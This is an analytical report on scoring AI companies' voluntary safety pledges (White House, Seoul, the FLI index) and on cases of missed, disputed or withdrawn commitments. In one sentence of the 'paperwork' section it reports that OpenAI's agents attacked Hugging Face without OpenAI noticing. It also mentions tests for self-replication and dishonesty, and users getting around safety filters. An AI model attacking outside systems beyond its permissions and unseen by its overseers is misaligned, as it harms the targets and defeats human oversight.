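The White House never set up a way to check its 2023 commitments, so outsiders had to do it. They usually use a scorecard, a list of yes-or-no or graded indicators filled in for each signatory. To make one, they split the pledge into indicators, decide what counts as evidence, have at least two people score each company, let the companies respond, and publish the scores with reasons. Small choices at any of these steps can greatly change a company's score.

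The most thorough example is the study by Wang and colleagues, who scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments.

### From eight promises to thirty indicators

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge, and scored 16 companies on every indicator. A company got one point for an indicator if its public documents showed it had done what the words described, and zero otherwise.

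A promise that names an act is easy to split. The companies had promised to include AI systems in their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Salesforce said it had kept this promise but never specified that its programme covered AI systems, so the researchers gave it no point.

When a promise is vague, the scorer has to decide what counts as keeping it. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point for the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams if it identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Another scorer could reasonably have required a budget, or accepted any named team, and got a very different result.

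A scorer also has to decide what to do when a promise doesn't apply to a company. Four of the indicators concerned marking audio and images as AI-made. A company that made neither, such as one with only text models, could get all four points without marking anything, as many points as Apple earned in total. It would have been fairer to mark these indicators "not applicable" and leave them out of that company's score.

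Counting every indicator equally gives more weight to promises that have more indicators. Public reporting has seven, while rewards for reporting flaws have two. Weighting the eight promises equally instead lowers the average score from 53% to 49% and moves Microsoft ahead of Google. Either method is defensible, but the scorer should choose one before seeing the results.

### Evidence, coders and a right of reply

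Wang and colleagues accepted as evidence only what companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. This rule treats companies alike and lets each one improve its score by publishing more. They searched for the material by hand and with an AI search tool.

A company's own documents rarely reveal that it broke a promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. A scorer who wants to find breaches as well as confirm good behaviour should also accept court filings, audit reports and well-sourced journalism.

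Two of the researchers scored every item independently, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The paper calls this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. If both had awarded points at random about half the time, they would have agreed on roughly half the items, so their actual agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect.

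The scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, and each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI's one-indicator lead over Anthropic is therefore too small to mean much, but the 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is much too large for such disagreements to explain.

The study's description of its method doesn't mention letting companies challenge their scores. That would have been useful, because companies bury documents deep in their websites and sometimes remove them. For a 2024 MIT Technology Review article that Wang and colleagues discuss, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. A scorer could combine both methods by sending each company its draft scores, allowing two or three weeks for a reply, and accepting new evidence only if the company publishes it. Otherwise companies could raise their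 scores with private assurances that nobody else can check.

The researchers published every score with its justification, so readers can check the headline figures. The results section gives an average of 53.3%, which matches the 256 points out of 480 in the full table. The abstract gives 52%, 53% or 54%, depending on the version.

A bigger discrepancy concerns the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with a copy run it. The abstracts report an average score of 17% on this promise, with eleven companies scoring zero, but in the table the average is 23% and ten companies scored zero. The difference is Palantir, which has all three security indicators in the table but is listed among the zeros in the text. The researchers may have changed Palantir's score without updating every figure. By either count, most signatories showed no evidence of securing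 their weights, but a reader who saw only the abstract couldn't have found the discrepancy.

### What the White House scorecard found

OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The averages below come from the full table by Wang and colleagues and include Palantir's disputed points.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
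|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 3 | 23% |

Companies did best on promises that also served their business. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which can also help sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk the pledge listed, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

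Companies scored low on their promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. This is harder to excuse than the low score for security. A company might have good reason to keep its defences secret, but outsiders have to know about a bug bounty to respond to it.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The September group had more than 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, only about two months less than the July group, so the later start probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The objection that late joiners look worse because they have had less time is fair for Apple, which signed only five months before the cutoff.

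The gap probably has more to do with the kind of company than with when it signed. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group, and they averaged 74.4%. None of the September signatories were members. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, signed on the first day too but scored 36.7%, below the September group's average. Forum members are mostly large developers with staff who write safety documents, and the Forum publishes guidance on keeping such commitments. A scorer could still make the comparison fairer to late joiners by rating every company at the same interval after it signed, such as twelve months.

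A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. To find out, a researcher would need scores from before the signing and from similar companies that never signed, as in the studies of chemical makers. Nobody has done this for the White House commitments.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future pledges. Commitments should be precise, stating both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They should fit each company or its role in the industry, because it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to guard its weights. They should also allow public verification, for example through a report, published six months after signing, that describes what the company did about each promise.

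The second recommendation is the hardest to follow in a joint pledge, because if every company negotiates its own list, each will try to drop the promises it finds inconvenient. But it is possible, since a 2024 White House pledge on sexual images made with AI gave Meta and Microsoft different duties for their different platforms.

The third recommendation is easier, though a company's report on itself still needs checking. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information because it had published material about its models, but the researchers expected it to share more than it had made public. They praised Anthropic for a web page listing each of its commitments beside what it had done, but didn't treat the page as proof that it had kept them all.

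### When a company is silent

How to treat missing evidence is often the choice that most affects a score. Suppose a pledge has 30 indicators, and the public record shows that a company met 12 and failed 6. Nobody outside the company can find evidence about the other 12.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as failure | 12 ÷ 30 | 40% |
| Silent items are left out | 12 ÷ 18 | 67% |
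| Silence counts as success | 24 ÷ 30 | 80% |

The last rule gives the upper limit, though nobody would propose using it. If the evidence on the 18 visible promises is right, the company kept between 40% and 80% of all its promises. The 67% figure is correct only if it kept its hidden promises at the same rate as its visible ones.

The main argument for counting silence as failure is that the company controls the evidence. It chose to make a public promise and got good press for it, so it can reasonably be expected to show whether it kept its word. If the scorer leaves silent items out, the company could also raise its score from 67% to 100% by removing the evidence of its six failures. If silence counts as failure, its score would stay at 40%.

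But the strict rule gives a company that admits to missing a deadline zero for that item, just as if it had kept quiet. Readers may also take a score of 40% to mean that the company broke 60% of its promises, when the evidence shows that it broke only 20%.

Leaving items out of the score when a company has said nothing about them avoids accusing it without evidence. The company may have an innocent reason for its silence, such as keeping thieves from learning how it guards its models, or not being free to publish something it shared with a government. This rule works best when the missing items are a fairly random sample, but they rarely are, because companies tend to publish what makes them look good.

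The scoring may also be unfair, because only one of the White House commitments required companies to publish evidence. Failing companies for silence on the others holds them to a promise they didn't make. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it is still appropriate to judge such prominent public commitments by what companies disclose. Their strict rule is defensible if readers understand that the 53% average is the share of promises for which they found public proof, and that companies didn't necessarily break the other 47%.

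A scorer can avoid most of this trouble by counting silence as failure only where the pledge required the company to publish something. If that requirement covers five of the twelve items on which the company was silent, the company fails those five, the scorer drops the other seven, and the score is 12 out of 23, or 52%. Whichever rule the scorer chooses, the report should put the three counts (12 met, 6 failed, 12 unknown) next to the percentage.

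### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to score because the framework was due by the Paris AI summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their frameworks when the Seoul summit began. Several others, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline. By March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* list included frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories, although xAI's was only a draft.

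| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
| Draft by March 2025, final version in August | xAI |
| Published a related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

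IBM summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. A lenient scorer might give them partial credit, but neither document did what the pledge asked. 01.AI and MiniMax had very little time, because the UK government added the later signatories' names only on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. By the end of the year, lack of time was no longer an excuse, and METR still counted twelve frameworks.

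That December count appears to be the latest one covering all the signatories. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still listed Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, as needing to publish a full framework. Mistral signed the European code, which requires companies to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have written one that the public can't see, but that would not meet the Seoul promise to publish.

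### A published framework can still be a weak one

Counting documents can make a pledge look more successful than it was. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a 2024 forum post, complains that people noticed which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to what the plans contained or whether companies followed them.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, graded the sixteen original signatories on whether they had fulfilled every part of the Seoul promise. Ten had not, including Meta and xAI, although both had published documents. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found that the thresholds were vague even at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. Ten of the sixteen appear on METR's March list, so counting published documents would have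 given a compliance rate of 63%, compared with 38% when counting only companies that fulfilled every part.

METR's own comparison of the twelve frameworks shows a similar drop. METR looked for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting development, and tests designed to bring out everything a model can do. All twelve frameworks include measures against misuse, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight set conditions for halting development. Only six contain all nine elements, those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

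Readers can learn little about an element's quality from its presence alone. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving phrases such as "may consider" lower scores than firm commitments. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

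| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the signatory publish a framework? (METR) | 12 of 20 did |
| Did it fulfil every part of the Seoul promise by February 2025? (Midas Project) | 6 of the first 16 did |
| Does the framework contain all nine common elements? (METR) | 6 of 12 do |
| How well does it match practice in other high-risk industries? (Stelling and colleagues) | Median 18%, best 34% |

The 18% score measures companies against a benchmark that the researchers call aspirational. Companies never promised in Seoul to manage risk like a nuclear plant, so the score doesn't mean they broke 82% of their promise. A more useful figure may be 51%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Nobody could dismiss those practices as impossible, because at least one AI company had already written each of them into its framework.

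Stelling and colleagues scored only what the documents contain, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set far too high, or for a promise it didn't keep. Most of them worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies and had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42 got special treatment.

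The documents also change quickly. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. METR now lists version 3.4, and Anthropic has since dropped a promise to pause. Scorers should therefore give the version and date of each document and keep a copy in case the company removes it.

### The AI Safety Index

The newest broad rating is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to information sharing. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Seven outside experts then graded each area from A to F, each deciding how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

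The scores below use the American grade scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Grade | Score | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No | No |
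| xAI | F | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Yes | No |

The index rates how safely a company behaves, not whether it kept its promises. DeepSeek got an F but broke no Seoul commitment, because it never made one. xAI published a framework but scored worse than Alibaba Cloud, which had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework.

Experts who choose the weights can count a serious failure more heavily than a missing web page, but their results are harder to check. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the seven experts agreed or one of them lowered a company's score. This matters when margins are small, as when Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

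The institute also campaigns on AI, and organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Its index is likely to reflect its worries about extinction and loss of control, though this doesn't make its grades wrong. No company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", the area that covers those risks.

Two scorecards can rank the same companies differently without either being wrong. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (21% to 20%) because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments. The index put Google DeepMind well ahead because it also counts factors such as research and information about released models. Someone checking the Seoul promise should give more weight to Stelling and colleagues' scores, while someone choosing a supplier might prefer the index.

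### Do scorecards reward paperwork?

The most serious complaint about scorecards is that they reward disclosure over safety. A company that has excellent security but never discusses it gets zero for securing its weights, while a careless rival may get a point for a well-written page. Large companies can also assign staff to write whatever the indicators require. OpenAI had the highest White House score, based on evidence up to the end of 2024, and in July 2026 its agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing. The gap of a year and a half makes the attack weak evidence against the score, but the attack does show why nobody should use a disclosure score to predict accidents.

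Disclosure is still useful because once a company publishes a specific claim, its staff, rivals and regulators can dispute it. In California, a false claim about managing catastrophic risk can be illegal. Scorecards may also help people outside the company put pressure on it. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's research on an older index that rates technology and telecoms companies on users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents, interviewed people from companies and civil society groups, and concluded that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information.

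The best remedy is probably to give two scores, one for what the company disclosed and one for what someone independent confirmed. A company's statement that it protects its model weights would count only towards the first, while an auditor's report that the protection worked would count towards both. Most companies would currently score close to zero on the second, and publishing that score would show how little has been independently confirmed.

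### A first scorecard for the 2026 accord

No outsider appears to have published a check yet on the White House accord, whose first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026. But scorers can choose their indicators now, before they know which companies will do badly. They could start with the five dated measures that the companies accepted in early December 2026, two months after signing the accord.

| Measure | Due | Evidence to ask for | Must the company announce it? |
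|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Who leads it and what it can stop | No |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name and confirmation | No |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 | The roadmap | Yes |
| Set minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | The standards, or the auditor's summary | No |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting | 31 January 2027 | The date of the meeting | No |

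Suppose one company carries out all five measures but publishes only its roadmap, while another publishes a roadmap and does nothing else. Both score 20% if measures without public evidence count as failures, and 100% if those measures are left out. Any scoring rule would give them the same score, because the accord requires public evidence for only one of the five measures.

The scorer has to ask the companies for the rest. In early February, a watchdog could send all six the same questions, with a deadline, and publish the answers in full. None of the questions would require a company to reveal a security secret. A company could still decline to name its auditor, but it would be refusing a simple request that its rivals may have answered. The scorecard could record that refusal separately from ordinary silence.

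## Pledges that were missed, softened or dropped

A scorecard can record that a company fell short without recording why, or whether the company disputes it. The company may have missed a deadline, or it may insist that it kept a promise its critics read differently. It may also have amended the promise to require less, or openly withdrawn it. A late report is still useful, but once a company withdraws its promise to publish one, people no longer have reason to expect it.

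| Case | Whose promise | What happened | Main fault or pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's safety framework, 2025 | Seoul pledge, then xAI's own | Missed deadline | "Plan to", and no rule about drafts |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Seoul pledge | Disputed reading | No date for reports, and no definition of "deploy" |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 | OpenAI's own | Reported shortfall that OpenAI hasn't explained | No method for calculating the 20% |
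| OpenAI's rival clause, 2025 | OpenAI's own | Softening by amendment | Competition |
| Anthropic's pause, 2026 | Anthropic's own | Open withdrawal | Competition, and safeguards it had never defined |

These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often companies keep their word.

### xAI's late framework

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. On 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened, xAI (2025) published a draft. It applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it covered nothing that xAI was then selling or training. Most of its limits were placeholders with example values, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a test of practical virology. xAI also made a new promise in the draft: "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months."

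xAI's three-month deadline for publishing its final safety framework was 10 May. The company let the date pass without acknowledging it, according to *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025). xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July and published the framework on 20 August, 102 days late. It doesn't appear to have given a reason for the delay.

xAI's final *Risk Management Framework* (2025) improves on the draft in some ways. It covers existing models and sets two firm limits for release. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure.

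But xAI also weakened some verbs. The draft said xAI "would immediately notify" the relevant law enforcement agencies if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, while the final version said it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted. The draft also said xAI "would" temporarily shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely, which the final version changed to "may".

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the biggest change from the draft was the loss of its test thresholds. This is slightly unfair, because the draft's thresholds were only examples and xAI turned one of them, the limit on lying, into a real limit. But xAI dropped even the example thresholds for six tests of biological and hacking ability. The critique is also right that 50% is a strange limit on lying, since a model could lie on almost half the test and still qualify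 for release.

Two drafting faults helped xAI here. The Seoul text left unclear whether a draft counts as a published framework, and "plan to" describes only an intention, which a company can fail to carry out. xAI (2025) wrote its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and dated it 30 December, two days before the law's deadline of 1 January 2026. This shows that xAI could meet a deadline, but one example doesn't prove that the penalty made the difference.

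Anthropic handled a much smaller delay more openly. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its own policy, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the limit to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. The change was convenient for a company that had just missed the limit, but readers could at least see both the missed deadline and the change, and judge the explanation for themselves.

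### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and limitations, and to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its rivals by "meaningful margins", but released it on 25 March 2025 without a safety report.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
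|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as "experimental" |
| 3 April | Told TechCrunch that this label explained the missing report |
| 16 April | Published a short model card, a document describing the model and its tests |
| 28 April | Added detailed test results and mentioned unnamed outside testers |
| Late June | Published a longer report |
| 29 August | Named three outside testers in a report by TIME |

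Google argued that an experimental release lets it collect feedback before the full launch, when it would publish the safety tests it had already run. But TIME pointed out that Google had already given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, which makes the release hard to describe as a limited trial.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from British parliamentarians. TIME counted 60 signatories, and the page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". A Google spokesperson disputed the charge, saying that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

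The Seoul text sets no date for reporting, which weakens the accusation about the late report. Google can say that it promised a report and published one. Critics can answer that people need a safety report when they start using a model, not three weeks later. Most readers of the pledge would probably have agreed with the critics, but Google's reading is possible.

The pledge's loose wording also weakens the accusation about testing. Google said it had tested the model internally before release, and the pledge asks signatories to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google later told TIME that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, but only after the release. Outside testing can do much less good by then, but the pledge didn't clearly require Google to involve the institute earlier.

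Google's defence is weakest on its promise to explain what role outsiders played. In April it didn't answer when Fortune asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model, according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. PauseAI's background document, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, sensibly distinguishes this promise, which it says Google explicitly violated, from the promise to assess risks, which it says Google violated only in spirit. Even the promise to explain outsiders' role doesn't clearly require a separate explanation for each model. The fairest verdict is probably that Google did what it had promised five months late, under a pledge that set no deadline.

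The letter asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work. If the Seoul pledge had included these points, the dispute would have been settled quickly.

OpenAI also used this kind of gap. It published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same delay as for Google's first model card. It published no report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

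The 2023 White House pledge listed self-replication among the abilities to test for, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could hack autonomously, which might be a step towards self-replication. That test is reasonable, but Meta had pledged to test for self-replication itself.

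### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power AI researchers need for almost every experiment. OpenAI made this promise on its own, not as part of a joint pledge, although it did so in the same month as the White House commitments.

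In May 2024 half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received this allocation and had got far less, from a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according to reports that Quartz summarised. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The company didn't immediately respond to Quartz and doesn't seem to have published figures showing how much the team received.

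The evidence comes from unnamed people, some of whom may have been unhappy with OpenAI, but their accounts agree. OpenAI could also argue that the four years don't end until July 2027, or that other teams' safety research counts. Outsiders couldn't easily disprove these arguments, because OpenAI didn't explain in the promise how to calculate the 20%.

If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it made the promise and doubled its total each year, it would have 800 units in the fourth year. The table shows how much the alignment effort would then receive under three readings of the promise.

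| Reading | Units in the fourth year | Share of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount, spread over four years | 5 | 0.6% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 2.5% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has that year | 160 | 20% |

The words "secured to date" rule out the last reading, though many people who saw "20%" in a headline probably assumed it. One of Fortune's sources said even the team didn't know whether the promise meant 20% or 5% a year. A checkable version would have specified the number of chip-hours per quarter and required OpenAI to publish how many the team used.

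### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

In version 2 of its own safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The revision added an exception under which OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

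In its announcement, OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes in what other leading developers do, and attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly admit the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced using the clause so far.

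There is a decent argument for an exception like this. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect fewer people but still inconvenience its customers. The public admission is also valuable, because a company under pressure could otherwise loosen its safeguards without telling anyone.

A careless rival makes the other conditions easier to meet. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, and OpenAI had promised a 9 but a rival released a dangerous model at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. It would also have to find that the drop didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, but that is easier to argue once the rival's model is available to everyone. A third company with a similar clause could then cite both companies to justify lowering its own safeguards. OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself, and the clause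 doesn't define "comparable".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of another change in the same revision, which made testing for large-scale disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the new version as a whole "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it contains little about how much assurance OpenAI needs before a release.

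### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is also one company's framework, but its promise to pause was the best-known safety commitment any AI company had made. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The October 2024 version kept the commitment, described in its changelog as one "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

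A footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions qualified the promise by letting Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's clause was therefore less unusual than its critics suggested.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general duty to pause. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what remains of the duty to pause.

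| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk | Delay as needed until it matches their safety |
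| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in the appendix, but it follows from the other rows and describes the situation Anthropic says it fears. One careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise in the second row, and the promise in the first row applies only while Anthropic is clearly ahead. Anthropic could still choose to pause, as it made explicit in April 2026. The most recent version of its policy, version 3.4, dated 8 July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

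Anthropic added new duties in exchange. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and maintain a public list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the risk anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The trust helps choose Anthropic's directors, and its members hold no shares in the company.

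### Would pausing alone have helped?

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admits in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but describes it as likely enough to prepare for.

The announcement by Anthropic (2026) adds practical reasons. Tests were much less conclusive than the company had expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic also told Business Insider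 that "heightened competition" was a factor, according to Firstpost.

These reasons support some change to the policy, but they don't show that pausing alone would be useless. Suppose three companies each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe. Together they create a risk of about 3%. If one stops, the total falls to about 2%, which is a large benefit even though the other two carry on. Anthropic's conclusion holds only if its pause would make the other two considerably more dangerous, perhaps because they would no longer have a careful rival to copy or compete with. This may be true, but it is hard to test, and a company that earns billions by continuing has a financial reason to believe it.

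Most of the facts weren't new either. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 and knew then that one company might be unable to meet the strictest standards alone. By its own account, it had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time its models needed those standards. The policy also had a serious drafting fault, because Anthropic had promised to stop unless it met requirements for its higher levels that it had left largely undefined. Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than keeping it on paper by writing easy requirements, which Anthropic says it could have done but chose not to because this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

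The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic answers that it always meant the policy to be "a living document". The policy could always change, so Anthropic didn't break its rules by rewriting them. But the promise to stop was useful to outsiders because they expected it to hold when stopping became expensive, and Anthropic removed it before that happened.

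The change also affects the Seoul pledge, in which companies promised to hold back models that are too dangerous, with no exception for when rivals are careless. On a plain reading, Anthropic's new policy could allow something the pledge forbids. But under the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they publicly explain the changes and their reasons, as Anthropic did. A signatory can apparently loosen the pledge's strongest promise by publishing an explanation, without asking the other signatories or the governments that hosted the summit.

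### A promise Anthropic kept at a cost

The same Anthropic policy also led to one of the clearest examples of a company keeping a safety promise when breaking it would have been easier. The 2023 version required stricter protections, known as ASL-3, for a model able to help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic introduced them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, after inconclusive tests.

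The protections included filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. These filters need extra computing power, and a version that Anthropic's researchers had tested earlier that year added about 24% to the cost of running a model. Filters also block some legitimate scientists, so Anthropic has to vet users and exempt those it trusts. A company looking for an excuse could have pointed to the inconclusive tests and released the model without these protections.

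But on 14 May, about a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by removing the requirement to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of people getting around the filters, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may well be right, but the timing made it look as though the company had weakened the standard to make it easier to meet before the release.

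Anthropic later said that it had introduced the protections "at reasonable costs" to the company. A long pause would have been far more expensive. Anthropic's record is therefore consistent with taking its promises seriously until they become too expensive, and nobody outside the company knows where that limit is.

### How to change a pledge openly

Companies sometimes need to change their promises because tests stop working and early drafts contain mistakes. A good procedure allows such changes but prevents companies from escaping a promise just as it starts to matter. It should apply only to changes that weaken a promise, so that companies can tighten their safeguards immediately.

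1. Publish the proposed text at least 30 days before it takes effect, and invite comments. In a joint pledge, the company should also notify the other signatories and the host.
2. Publish a marked-up copy that shows every change. If the company has rewritten the whole document, a table should list each old promise beside its replacement, or state that the company has dropped it.
3. Give the evidence that has changed since the company made the promise, such as a failed test method or a rival's release. This helps readers tell a new fact from a new preference.
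4. Get approval from someone who doesn't gain from the change. The team waiting to launch a model shouldn't decide, and neither should executives whose pay depends on the launch.
5. Make no change while a model is crossing a threshold. The freeze should start when the company can no longer confidently rule out that the model has reached it, and end when the required safeguards are in place.
6. Replace the old promise with one that outsiders can check, with a named act, a date and published evidence.

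The table applies these steps to Anthropic's version 3.0 and to OpenAI's April 2025 revision.

| Step | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | No, it published the policy on the day it took effect | None apparent |
| Marked-up copy | No, but it published a long explanation | Apparently only a summary of changes |
| New evidence | Partly, on testing and security | No, the clause prepares for something a rival might do |
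| Independent approval | Partly, since the board approves changes after consulting the trust | None announced |
| No change near a threshold | Doubtful | Doubtful |
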